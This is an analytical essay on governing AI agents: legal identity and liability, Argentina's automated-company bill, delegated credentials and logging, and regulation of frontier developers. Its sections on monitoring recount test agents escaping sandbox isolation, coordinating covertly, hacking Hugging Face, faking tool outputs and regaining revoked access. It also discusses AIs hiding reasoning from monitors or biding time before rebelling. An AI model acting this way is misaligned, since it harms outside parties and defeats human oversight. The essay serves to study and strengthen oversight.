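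The Walmart example was meant to show that holding only the company liable is not enough, because an employee may have private goals. The A-corp scheme has the same problem, since the A-corp is the only thing inside it that a court can hold liable. A subordinate AI with its own goals has no legal identity, so it is like a Walmart employee whom nobody can prosecute. Arbel and colleagues would rely on the manager to monitor the AI and cancel its token. That may be easier than supervising people, because software can check every action, but they don't test this.

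Finally, agents that share goals may not all belong to the same company. Two rival A-corps could use the same model as their manager, and the two managers might be more like each other than like the cheaper models working under them. If both managers pursue the same result, regardless of which of them achieves it, they are like the second pair of twins. One A-corp could take the legal risks while the other kept the assets. Agents can also cooperate without a common manager, as some did through GitHub in UK AISI's July 2026 test.

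Arbel and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They accept that lower-level agents may not share the managers' goals, and that a large, united group of them doing valuable work might end up setting the A-corp's goals. They also have some evidence that models respond to incentives, including an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change. This supports the idea that a penalty can affect an agent's choices, but it doesn't show that a group of agents would organise itself into a stable company. Testing that would require experiments with many agents, shared budgets and real opportunities to cheat.

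### Objections that the authors answer

One of three objections Arbel and colleagues consider is that they treat software as if it were human, when AIs don't fear punishment or enjoy rewards. They reply that the scheme needs only agents whose behaviour changes when its consequences change. This seems right, since an agent that avoids an expensive flight because of a budget could avoid an unlawful act in the same way.

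Another objection is that an AI might behave well only until it has enough power to stop, and that an A-corp would help it gather resources in the meantime. They answer that the resources would at least be visible and that a court could confiscate them. They add that a lawful way to pursue its goals would make rebellion less attractive to the AI, and that other A-corps that benefit from the legal order would have reasons to defend it. These replies work best for AIs with modest goals. An AI that could gain far more by taking control than by trading would still have a reason to wait, and the A-corps supposed to stop it might run on the same model.

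The last objection is that successful A-corps would gradually leave AIs in control of much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that someone will collect the profits from automation in any case, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also keep AIs out of critical sectors. But both measures depend on human voters still having enough political power to impose them, which is part of what the objectors doubt.

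### Is it enough to hold humans liable?

Many legal scholars would consider thin identity enough. Arbel and colleagues quote the law professor Jack Balkin, who says the key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings" when robots and AI cause injuries. They also cite Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who argue that responsibility should stay with people and the companies that deploy agents.

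Arbel and colleagues reply that liability can't deter someone who had no practical way of preventing the harm. But a company that must pay for all the harm its agents do, even without fault, still chooses whether to use them, how many to run and what permissions to give them, and liability can influence those choices. The recruiter, for instance, could have given its agent read-only access.

Unlike Walmart, AI developers can also retrain a model. A penalty that leads laboratory A to retrain its model will do more good than one that leaves a single A-corp short of money. The case for penalising agents is stronger where nobody can reach the developer or the user, as may happen with a freely downloadable model running abroad. But such agents are also the least likely to register.

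An A-corp could weaken human liability. Arbel and colleagues would normally give its owners limited liability, meaning they could lose no more than they had invested, partly to encourage people to use the new form. Suppose a recruiter puts €2,000 into an A-corp and withdraws the profits every month. If the A-corp then causes €50,000 of damage, the victims may recover very little.

Courts can sometimes make owners pay personally, for example if they gave a company too little capital or used it to hide fraud. Owners also remain liable for their own negligence. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules strictly to A-corps, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed. But victims would first have to convince a court that the owner's conduct justified personal liability, and the people most attracted by limited liability may be those with the riskiest agents.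 Compulsory insurance would be a simpler safeguard.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki goes further and argues for banning businesses run by algorithms, on the grounds that they would mostly be useful for crime. LoPucki also worries that they would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues think governments could limit this by controlling access to US markets and to compute.

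On balance, the case for thin identity is strong, and most of it doesn't depend on A-corps. A government could require businesses to register their agents and disclose who owns them without letting AIs control property. Thick identity would become more valuable if agents held resources that their owners couldn't easily replace or take away.

### Legal duties without personhood

*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) proposes a smaller change, which is to give AI agents legal duties as part of a plan for "law-following AI", meaning agents designed to refuse illegal instructions. The law places duties on persons, and AI agents aren't persons, so strictly there is currently no law for them to follow.

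One solution is to treat an AI agent as breaking the law whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe calls this the Fictive Approach and prefers the Actual Approach, in which the law places real duties on AI agents but need not give them any rights, such as the right to own property or to sue.

O'Keefe's main reason is that the comparison with a human may become too strained. A judge would have to imagine a person who copies themselves, talks to hundreds of people at once and erases their own memory. The comparison also fails for a law that applies only to AI, because no human could break it. But the comparison still works for many ordinary cases. For example, it is clear without a new theory of AI that a human assistant shouldn't have deleted the photographs.

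A more immediate benefit of giving AI agents legal duties is that victims could use vicarious liability. It doesn't currently help the applicant who lost the photographs, because software can't commit a legal wrong. If the orchestrator had legal duties, and the legislature extended vicarious liability to AI agents, a court could make the recruiter pay for the orchestrator's wrong without finding that the recruiter itself was careless. The orchestrator wouldn't need money of its own, because the recruiter would pay the damages.

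This approach mostly needs thin identity. If several of the recruiter's agents could have broken the duty, the recruiter is liable whichever one did. The exception is a duty that depends on knowledge. Suppose one subagent reads a message saying that a folder contains family photographs, and another, which never received the message, deletes the folder. The subagents knowingly deleted personal files only if they count as one actor. O'Keefe suggests that courts may need rules for when several instances count as identical actors, but doesn't propose any.

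### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed companies run by AI, but they are not yet part of Argentine law. His government sent a bill to Congress on 29 May 2026. It would replace the companies law in force since 1972, according to Muñoz (2026) in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib discuss the bill in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Under Article 14, an automated company would have to declare its automation in its charter and include "Automatizada" in its name. It would be liable with its own assets for harm its AI agents caused.

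Press reports differ on how much human involvement the bill requires. PYMNTS's headline is *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026), but Lopez's *Milei Wants Argentina to Be the First Home for AI-Run Firms* (2026) reports that the draft still needs a human in charge. The government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to it and share its profits and losses. An AI agent therefore apparently couldn't own a company by itself, but this definition doesn't settle who has to manage the company.

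The writer Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that the danger is personhood without identification. They criticise the bill for having no registry of digital keys and no disclosure of a company's ultimate owners. Without these, a victim might not be able to find out which company's agent caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues are right that a word in a company's name doesn't help with this. But a registry wouldn't fully answer Harari's objection, because a company with known owners can still lawfully gain a great deal of political influence.

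The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a separate bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), would combine provisions for automated companies with rules on identifying their real owners.

The government's bill stalled in the Senate until its supporters revived the committee debate on 11 August, as Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado*. It had still not become law on 27 September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it a leap into the void. No vote appears to have followed.

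## What can a monitor see when an agent delegates?

Registering agents and their owners helps an investigator only if someone also recorded what the agents did. When an agent delegates, several companies hold parts of that record. A monitor (a person or program that watches an agent for signs of trouble) can observe the agent's activity from four places: the model provider's servers, the scaffold's logs, the deployer's own network and servers, and the outside service where the agent's actions take effect.

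### Four views of the hiring agent

| Place | The five subagents | The call to laboratory B | The script |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Laboratory A's servers | Their prompts and replies, if A hosts the smaller model; otherwise only what the orchestrator sent them and got back | The orchestrator's request and the scores it received | The text of the script, but not the run |
| The scaffold's logs | All five, and which agent started them | The request and the scores, but nothing that happened inside B | The writing and scheduling of the script, but not the run |
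| The recruiter's network and servers | At most some extra traffic | A connection to B, if the agent runs on the recruiter's machines | The run, including the connection to the cloud folders |
| The cloud storage company | Nothing that identifies them | Nothing | Only the deletions, under the recruiter's account |

Laboratory A can see the whole conversation so far, including the results of tool calls, because each request normally contains it. But the subagents have separate conversations, and unless the scaffold labels them, A may see only six streams of requests from one customer. Laboratory B sees the interview transcripts and its own scores, but doesn't know whether anybody was rejected.

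The scaffold's logs give the best view of the run, if the vendor keeps them. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) recommends deciding before deployment what each agent may do and what the system must log. In its example, an orchestrator and three subagents prepare hospital patients for discharge. The log covers every access to patient data, and the subagents may not start conversations with other agents outside their assigned task. A log like this would record the hiring agent scheduling its script but would end before the script ran.

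If the applicant complains about the missing photographs, the storage company can confirm only that the recruiter's account deleted them. The rest of the explanation is in the recruiter's and the vendor's records, but nothing in the storage company's record would lead an investigator to the vendor.

Better records won't always identify a culprit. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish gaps in the record from cases where the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to find. They add that some harms have no decisive step, because they result from many individually reasonable actions. In the case of the photographs, the problem is mostly gaps in the record. The rejection of older applicants is closer to a harm with no decisive step, since it took both laboratory B's scores and somebody's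 choice of a cut-off.

Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment, the AI Village, in which an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. An agent running on Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it. A monitor that read only the messages between agents would have missed how the mistake spread.

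### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and the agents searched other companies' systems for ways to pass.

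Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests, but agents left messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the server as a message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. A delegation tree for any one test would have left out nearly all the other agents.

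Hugging Face, the target of the attack, used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company could reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials the attackers had touched, but didn't know which model was behind the attack.

OpenAI had the other three views because it provided the models, ran the scaffold and owned the network, but it was slow to work out what was happening. One of its teams noticed an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run doing the same, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

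Another alert on 19 July started the investigation that connected the two companies' records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server, and both companies had found the same account at a third company. They had, in effect, matched their logs by hand, a week after the main intrusion ended. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement the next day and later reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

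OpenAI had a suitable monitor but wasn't running it on these tests. The monitor reads a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the model writes before acting. OpenAI calculates that the monitor's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate probably overstates the monitor's performance somewhat, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. Even so, the delay seems to have come less from missing records than from nobody looking at them together.

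An agent had deliberately faked a tool's output in more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research examined. All the examples they saw were tests that a reader could easily spot, and they found no case of an agent changing a transcript's original source. A scaffold should still store its logs where the agent can't write to them.

On 20 July, after the damage had occurred, OpenAI staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and blocked ExploitGym entirely. OpenAI then mostly used model weights to decide what to treat as one system. By 23 July it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, though on 29 July it found one more version still running. It also stopped training and running models derived from the main one.

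OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol differently, keeping the commercial version available even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. It argues that the tested agents lacked the safeguards in its products. It measured how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that using ChatGPT's usual scaffold and system prompt could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI therefore drew the boundary around a configuration for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas for the other model it had drawn it around a family of weights.

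Both choices are defensible. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had increased over a training run that contributed to the research model, which is a good reason to suspect the weights. But neither boundary matches the group of agents that worked together. Some instances of the research model stayed out of the attack on ethical grounds. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model, in a different run, used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the package server.

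Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins from its own tests. In UK AISI's July test, the first sign of trouble came from the network, so network monitoring is still useful even though it shows little about why an agent acted.

### Identifiers and credentials

OpenAI had given many test runs the same credential for its package server, so the credential alone couldn't show which agent had sent a request. The simplest improvement is to give each agent its own identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes attaching identifiers to instances, such as one chat session with Claude 3, so that anyone dealing with an instance could look up information about it. The paper compares these to aircraft identifiers, each of which picks out one plane, such as a Boeing 747, but can also lead to information about other 747s.

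Labelling records by instance works well because the label remains useful after the instance has ended, even though an instance may be a poor unit for a court to punish. Chan thinks identifiers are most justified where an AI system could have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people. The subagent that interviews applicants would therefore qualify for one. A subagent that only sorts files for the orchestrator probably needs no identifier outside the vendor's own logs.

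An identifier doesn't show who is responsible for an agent, though. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which found only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. They recommend linking each agent's identifier to a named person responsible for that agent.

A delegated credential goes further by recording what the principal allowed the agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* and *OpenID Connect for Agents* both build on OpenID Connect, a standard that many websites use to let people sign in with an existing account. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) combines three digital tokens, one for the user, one for the agent and one for the permission that connects them. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) sets rules for passing such permissions along a chain. For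 the hiring agent, the process could work like this:

1. The recruiter signs in, and its login service issues a token confirming who it is.
2. The orchestrator has its own token, which carries information about the agent.
3. On Monday the recruiter signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It lets the orchestrator read applicants' shared folders until Friday, and includes an address where services can check whether the recruiter has cancelled it.
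4. The orchestrator starts a subagent and gives it a narrower permission, to read ten applicants' folders for two hours.
5. The subagent asks the storage company for a CV. The company checks every link back to the recruiter, confirms that no link grants more than the one before it, and checks the time limits and any cancellation. It then sends the file and records the chain.
6. On Wednesday the recruiter withdraws the vacancy and revokes Monday's token. The subagents' permissions depend on it, so the storage company should refuse their next requests.

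Under this scheme the photographs would have survived. The recruiter granted only permission to read, so no subagent could pass on permission to delete. The script would also have failed because it ran after Friday. The storage company's log would list the recruiter, the orchestrator and the subagent instead of one account name.

All of this fails if the script can use the recruiter's ordinary login. Reid and colleagues advise against letting agents act under their principal's credentials or credentials that several agents share. A vendor could follow that advice without waiting for a new standard.

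Revocation also depends on how often services check an agent's authority. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checks its authority only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller has no reason to suspect a problem, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's disputes process. The remedy is to check authority again before every important action.

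**Permissions that can only narrow.** OIDC-A requires that no delegated permission exceed the grantor's own. This rule is close to delegation-invariant for actions like deleting a file, since an orchestrator without that permission can't obtain it by starting more subagents. It works less well for quantities. If an orchestrator may spend €100 and gives each of five subagents the same allowance, every subagent complies with the rule, but together they can spend €500. Something has to keep a running total for the whole tree, as Claude Code's spending cap does.

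An agent that lacks a permission might also ask for help from another agent that has it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. According to Reid and colleagues, language models are especially prone to it because they generally don't question the authority of whoever sends them instructions. The agent that receives the request therefore needs to check whether the principal approved this particular action, not just whether it has permission to carry it out.

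**Trace identifiers.** Engineers already use a simpler tool to follow a request through many programs. The first program generates a random number, called a trace identifier, and every later program copies it into its own log and passes it on. Each step also gets its own number and records the number of the step that started it. An investigator can then search several logs for the same trace identifier and reconstruct the tree of steps.

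A trace identifier is easy to add, but any program can drop it or copy another program's, so it isn't proof and can only supplement a signed credential. The scaffold could also write the identifier into every file and scheduled job that an agent creates. In the photographs case, the recruiter's server would then log the identifier when the script ran, which would connect the deletions to the original run days after it ended. This is probably the easiest way to make that connection, provided the scaffold adds the identifier automatically and doesn't rely on the agent to do it.

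### Who can require these tools?

A vendor can label its own agents' files, but it can't make a stranger's agent carry a credential. The Australian report is organised around this difference, and sorts deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote it for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it on 10 August 2026. The report doesn't commit the government to any policy.

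| Tier | Common governance | What a deployer can still control | In the hiring example |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | Everything: complete logs, narrow permissions, limits on subagents, shutdown | The orchestrator and its subagents |
| Federated | Several organisations accept an agreement or a platform's terms | Its own agents; the agreement can require shared identities, signed logs and joint testing | Laboratory B's service, if it is an agent working under a contract |
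| Open | None that everyone has to accept | Its own agents' permissions and whom they deal with | An unknown scoring service, or an applicant's own AI agent |

In the singular tier, the main danger in stopping an agent is that its subagents keep running. Reid and colleagues suggest that shutting down an orchestrator should also shut down everything it started. Time limits and caps on the number of subagents would contain any that survived. But the framework defines an agent by its loop of planning, acting and observing. The script has no such loop, so a shutdown that covers only agents would leave it on the server's scheduler. The shutdown procedure should also cover scheduled jobs.

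In the federated tier, each organisation's log covers only what happens inside that organisation. Participants can agree on common identities and have each organisation sign the records of its own agents. A signature commits the organisation to its account and makes later changes detectable, although, as Reid and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that an action happened. If laboratory B had to sign a record of every score, it couldn't easily revise the record after an applicant sued.

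Nobody can impose such an arrangement in the open tier. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile and giving one's own agents few tools. Deployers can also adopt voluntary identity standards. The technical standards are fairly mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. Different vendors' identity systems may also be incompatible, and it isn't clear which institution should connect them.

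Revoking a credential is also harder here, because no central provider is connected to every service that might check it. Current systems work around this by issuing credentials that expire quickly, which is inconvenient for agents that run for months.

Payment systems are further along in identifying agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both the merchant's and cardholder's banks recognise that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder. A card network can require this because everyone who accepts its cards has agreed to its rules. Cloud storage companies and job boards could presumably do something similar through their terms of service.

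The tiers help identify who can fix a problem, but they don't determine where a system ends. If laboratory B's service makes one model call and returns a score, it is a tool under the report's definition, and the hiring agent may still be in the singular tier. If B rebuilds the service as an agent that does its own research on candidates, the same request falls into another tier. The recruiter may not be able to tell which kind of service it is using.

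The singular tier can also include more than one company. When a vendor runs an agent or model for a customer, Reid and colleagues treat the two as jointly deploying one agent. That makes sense for assigning responsibility, but it doesn't give the recruiter access to the vendor's logs or laboratory A's. The recruiter would have to secure that access in its contracts.

A deployment can change tier without the deployer doing anything. If an applicant sends an AI agent to the interview, the recruiter's system is interacting with an unknown agent. The report warns that systems built for human customers are easy to misclassify for this reason. For now, most organisations are not at the higher tiers. In mid-2026 the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, except in coding, which is why much of the analysis of the open tier is about what might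 happen.

### The costs of seeing more

The most complete monitoring would send every prompt, reply and tool result to one place. For the hiring agent, that place would hold interview transcripts, health information from CVs and the contents of private folders, and it would be an attractive target for thieves. Even an identifier alone can reveal private information. A storage company that sees the recruiter's credential on a request for a folder learns that the folder's owner is looking for a job.

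Companies can often share much less and still detect a problem. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Similarly, the vendor, laboratory B and the storage company could share the trace identifiers, times, permissions and types of action in agents' logs, and keep the content to themselves unless an investigator needs it.

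This would also protect most trade secrets. The vendor doesn't want laboratory B to see its prompts, and B doesn't want to explain how it scores applicants. Reid and colleagues agree that participants don't have to make their agents fully open to inspection. But the argument for secrecy is weaker once someone has been harmed, and the EU's product liability rules already let courts order limited disclosure.

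The effort of monitoring depends largely on who or what reads the logs. If each of the hiring agent's five subagents produces a million tokens, the total is about 3.75 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to get through them, far longer than filling the vacancy by hand. Reviewers who face too many alerts or approval requests also tend to stop examining them properly. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when the queue exceeds it. They also suggest inserting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

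AI can do most of the log reading, and Hugging Face estimates that it cut the analysis from days to hours. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. A smaller firm might not have the hardware to do the same.

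OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for any training or evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more capable Astra-class models, the requirement covers all work with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Basing the requirement on model capability keeps monitoring costs down, but it leaves out groups of weaker agents, however large the group. A rule that also covered any run above a set total budget or with access to outside systems would catch some of these groups.

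If developers penalise a model during training for what a monitor finds in its chain of thought, the model may learn to hide its reasoning instead of changing its behaviour. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the monitor's scores out of training. They also warn that training for efficiency could make agents' reasoning and messages harder for people to read, even if nobody intends this. Records of actions are therefore a safer basis for oversight than records of reasoning, though they usually reveal problems later.

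For actions that are hard to undo, a delay may help more than more detailed logging. Reid and colleagues propose a waiting period before agents' transactions become final. If the storage company kept deleted files for 30 days and notified their owners, the applicant could recover the photographs without knowing anything about the orchestrator, its subagents or the script.

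## Would regulating companies instead of models settle the boundary?

When one company develops and runs a whole group of agents, an inspector can get most of the records from one place. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that AI laws should apply to the few companies developing the most powerful AI and cover all of each company's risky activities. The law would then apply to such a company whether it used one large model or a hundred small ones.

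### The case against regulating models

They object partly to training-compute thresholds. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used too little compute for California's vetoed SB 1047 to have covered it. Epoch AI also suggests regulating organisations, to avoid having to define compute precisely.

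A better threshold wouldn't fix everything, because some risks don't come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable autonomous agent that contains no dangerous secrets about biological weapons and a much weaker model that contains some. Neither may be very dangerous by itself, but the two together could be. Ball and Ramakrishnan also see no reason to assume that hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one big model just because each took less compute to train.

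Regulating the company also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Suppose a model above the threshold helps invent a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. Under a model-based law, somebody has to decide whether the successor is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers regularly report major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything they are training, storing or deploying. Developers would also report any especially risky decision between those reports, whether it involved a new model or a new way of combining old ones.

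Some proponents of regulating AI companies compare them to banks. A manufacturer's actions rarely make a medicine more dangerous after it ships, so US law regulates medicines one by one. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so much of banking law applies to the bank itself. An AI agent is more like the financial product, since its provider can change the model or the prompts while customers are using it.

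### Which companies would be covered?

Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The term refers to work on developing or training advanced general-purpose models. They chose a high figure to spare startups and let regulators concentrate on the five to ten US companies at the frontier. They also expect companies' spending to change more slowly than the technology and to be easier for legislators to follow.

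The $1 billion threshold is only an illustration, and the choice of what to count matters more than the figure. Suppose a company spends $900 million developing models and $5 billion running them for customers. The company falls outside the sample law because running a finished model isn't research and development. A test based on all spending on AI compute, which Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention, would include it. Moving work from training to run time can therefore affect whether a company is covered, though it makes no difference once the company is covered.

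### What California and New York have enacted

California's SB 53 applies a test of company size, but only after a test of the model. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a "frontier developer" is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", meaning a model whose training uses more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, "together with its affiliates", had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue test was meant to protect startups. A California State Assembly committee had earlier proposed a threshold of $100 million.

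Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the plan must cover internal governance and the security of unreleased weights. They must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

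These duties govern how a company behaves, but nearly all of them concern its frontier models. The table uses invented figures to compare SB 53 with Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law.

| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue | AI research and development | Large under SB 53? | Covered by the sample law? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Laboratory A | 3 × 10²⁶ | $2 billion | $3 billion | Yes | Yes |
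| New laboratory with few customers | 2 × 10²⁶ | $20 million | $2 billion | No, but still a frontier developer | Yes |
| Software giant with many mid-sized models | 5 × 10²⁵ | $40 billion | $4 billion | No | Yes |
| The hiring agent's vendor | None | $10 million | $4 million | No | No |

The software giant, for example, could connect hundreds of its models into one system and still have no duties as a frontier developer under SB 53.

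New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January, has the same definitions of "affiliate", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), which fits the comparison with banks rather well.

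The version the governor signed in December 2025 was closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. According to Cooley, it defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. Revenue is easier for outsiders to check, but it is a poor guide to what a laboratory can build before it has many customers.

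### Laboratory A and its customers

In the table, laboratory A's main model is above SB 53's threshold. Suppose the smaller model that A distilled for the subagents is below the threshold. The sample law covers A, and regulators could set duties covering both models, A's internal use of them and how they work together.

Under SB 53, A is a large frontier developer because of its main model, but its plan for catastrophic risks doesn't have to cover the smaller model. If A's staff used a thousand instances of the smaller model to write code, A's summaries of risks from internal use could leave out this use too.

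SB 53 also gives A some control over where one model ends and the next begins, because A's published plan has to describe how A "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". A change to the scaffold probably doesn't count as modifying the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that developers often change their systems without giving outside assessors early access, for example by altering how several instances of a model coordinate. It recommends auditing the whole organisation, partly because people can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. That would help, at least if all the accounts were at the same company.

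Neither SB 53 nor the sample law covers the vendor, which trains no models. The vendor's combination of models from laboratories A and B might be able to do things that neither laboratory has tested. Even if both laboratories are covered, neither necessarily knows what the other's model does in the product. Entity-based regulation works well when a company moves work around internally, but much less well when several companies share the work.

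The job applicants wouldn't gain much either way. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Ball and Ramakrishnan also limit their proposal to the novel risks of the most advanced systems. They don't rule out separate rules on particular uses of AI, but they warn that such rules can apply very broadly. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill they discuss, an employer might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement.

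### Moving work to another company

**Subsidiaries.** A company that spends $1.8 billion could divide the work among three subsidiaries spending $600 million each. Read literally, the sample law would cover none of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that US courts and regulators already have several ways to deal with this:

- Courts can "pierce the corporate veil", which means holding owners responsible for a company's obligations.
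- Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- Labour law can treat nominally separate companies as one "integrated enterprise".
- Banking law looks at whether companies are under common control.

They add that evasion would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. That seems right for the largest laboratories, but veil piercing usually requires persuading a court after something has gone wrong. A law that added up the spending of all companies under common control would be simpler.

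SB 53 and the RAISE Act count a company's revenue together with that of its affiliates. Both define affiliates as those that control the company, are controlled by it, or are "under common control" with it, directly or through intermediaries. If laboratory A moved its training into a subsidiary with no sales, A's $2 billion would still count, and the subsidiary would be a large frontier developer.

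But the statutes don't add up affiliates' compute this way. Two of A's subsidiaries could therefore split a frontier model's training without either becoming a frontier developer, just as two unrelated companies could. California could argue that the parent company "initiated the training" and intended to use all of the compute. New York has a stronger argument, because its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". This definition might also cover unrelated companies that plan a training run together.

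It is less clear when an investor counts as an affiliate. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that major investors could, in which case a startup with almost no revenue could be "large" because of who funds it. SB 53 doesn't define control, but an investor with 20% of a startup's shares and no say in its decisions probably doesn't control it.

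New York will collect some of the information needed to check for hidden affiliates. A privately held large frontier developer will have to disclose everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did at any time in the previous five years. However, only companies that already count as large have to file, so the disclosure won't do much to expose a company that hides affiliates to stay below $500 million.

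Suppose laboratory A pays an independent company $200 million to train a frontier model. A spending test works fairly well here, because the payment is still money A spent on research and development. A revenue test works badly if the contractor has only $300 million in revenue, including A's payment. The contractor is then a frontier developer but not a large one, and A isn't its affiliate because buying from a company isn't the same as controlling it. The outcome would depend largely on whether commissioning the model counts as initiating its training.

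If A publishes a frontier model's weights, it still has to publish the report that SB 53 requires when a developer deploys a model, because "deploy" includes making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Once the weights are public, anyone can run a copy on their own machines, and A can't monitor or withdraw the copies. A law that covers only large developers won't cover most of the people running those copies.

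A separate draft statute by Ball would treat whoever fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. This identifies someone who could be responsible for that version, but a small company that fine-tunes a model would still fall below a $1 billion spending threshold.

### Large companies with harmless products and small companies with dangerous ones

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the governor, calls generic tests of company size "generally undesirable". It argues that such tests can miss small companies with influential models, such as DeepSeek, and that even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by measures such as headcount. It also raises concerns about applying them to established companies in other industries that are only exploring AI.

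A test based on AI development spending mostly answers the concern about covering established companies with small AI projects. A carmaker with $100 billion in sales and a $50 million chatbot project, for example, isn't covered. SB 53's revenue test isn't specific to AI revenue, but it applies only to companies that have trained a very large model or started to.

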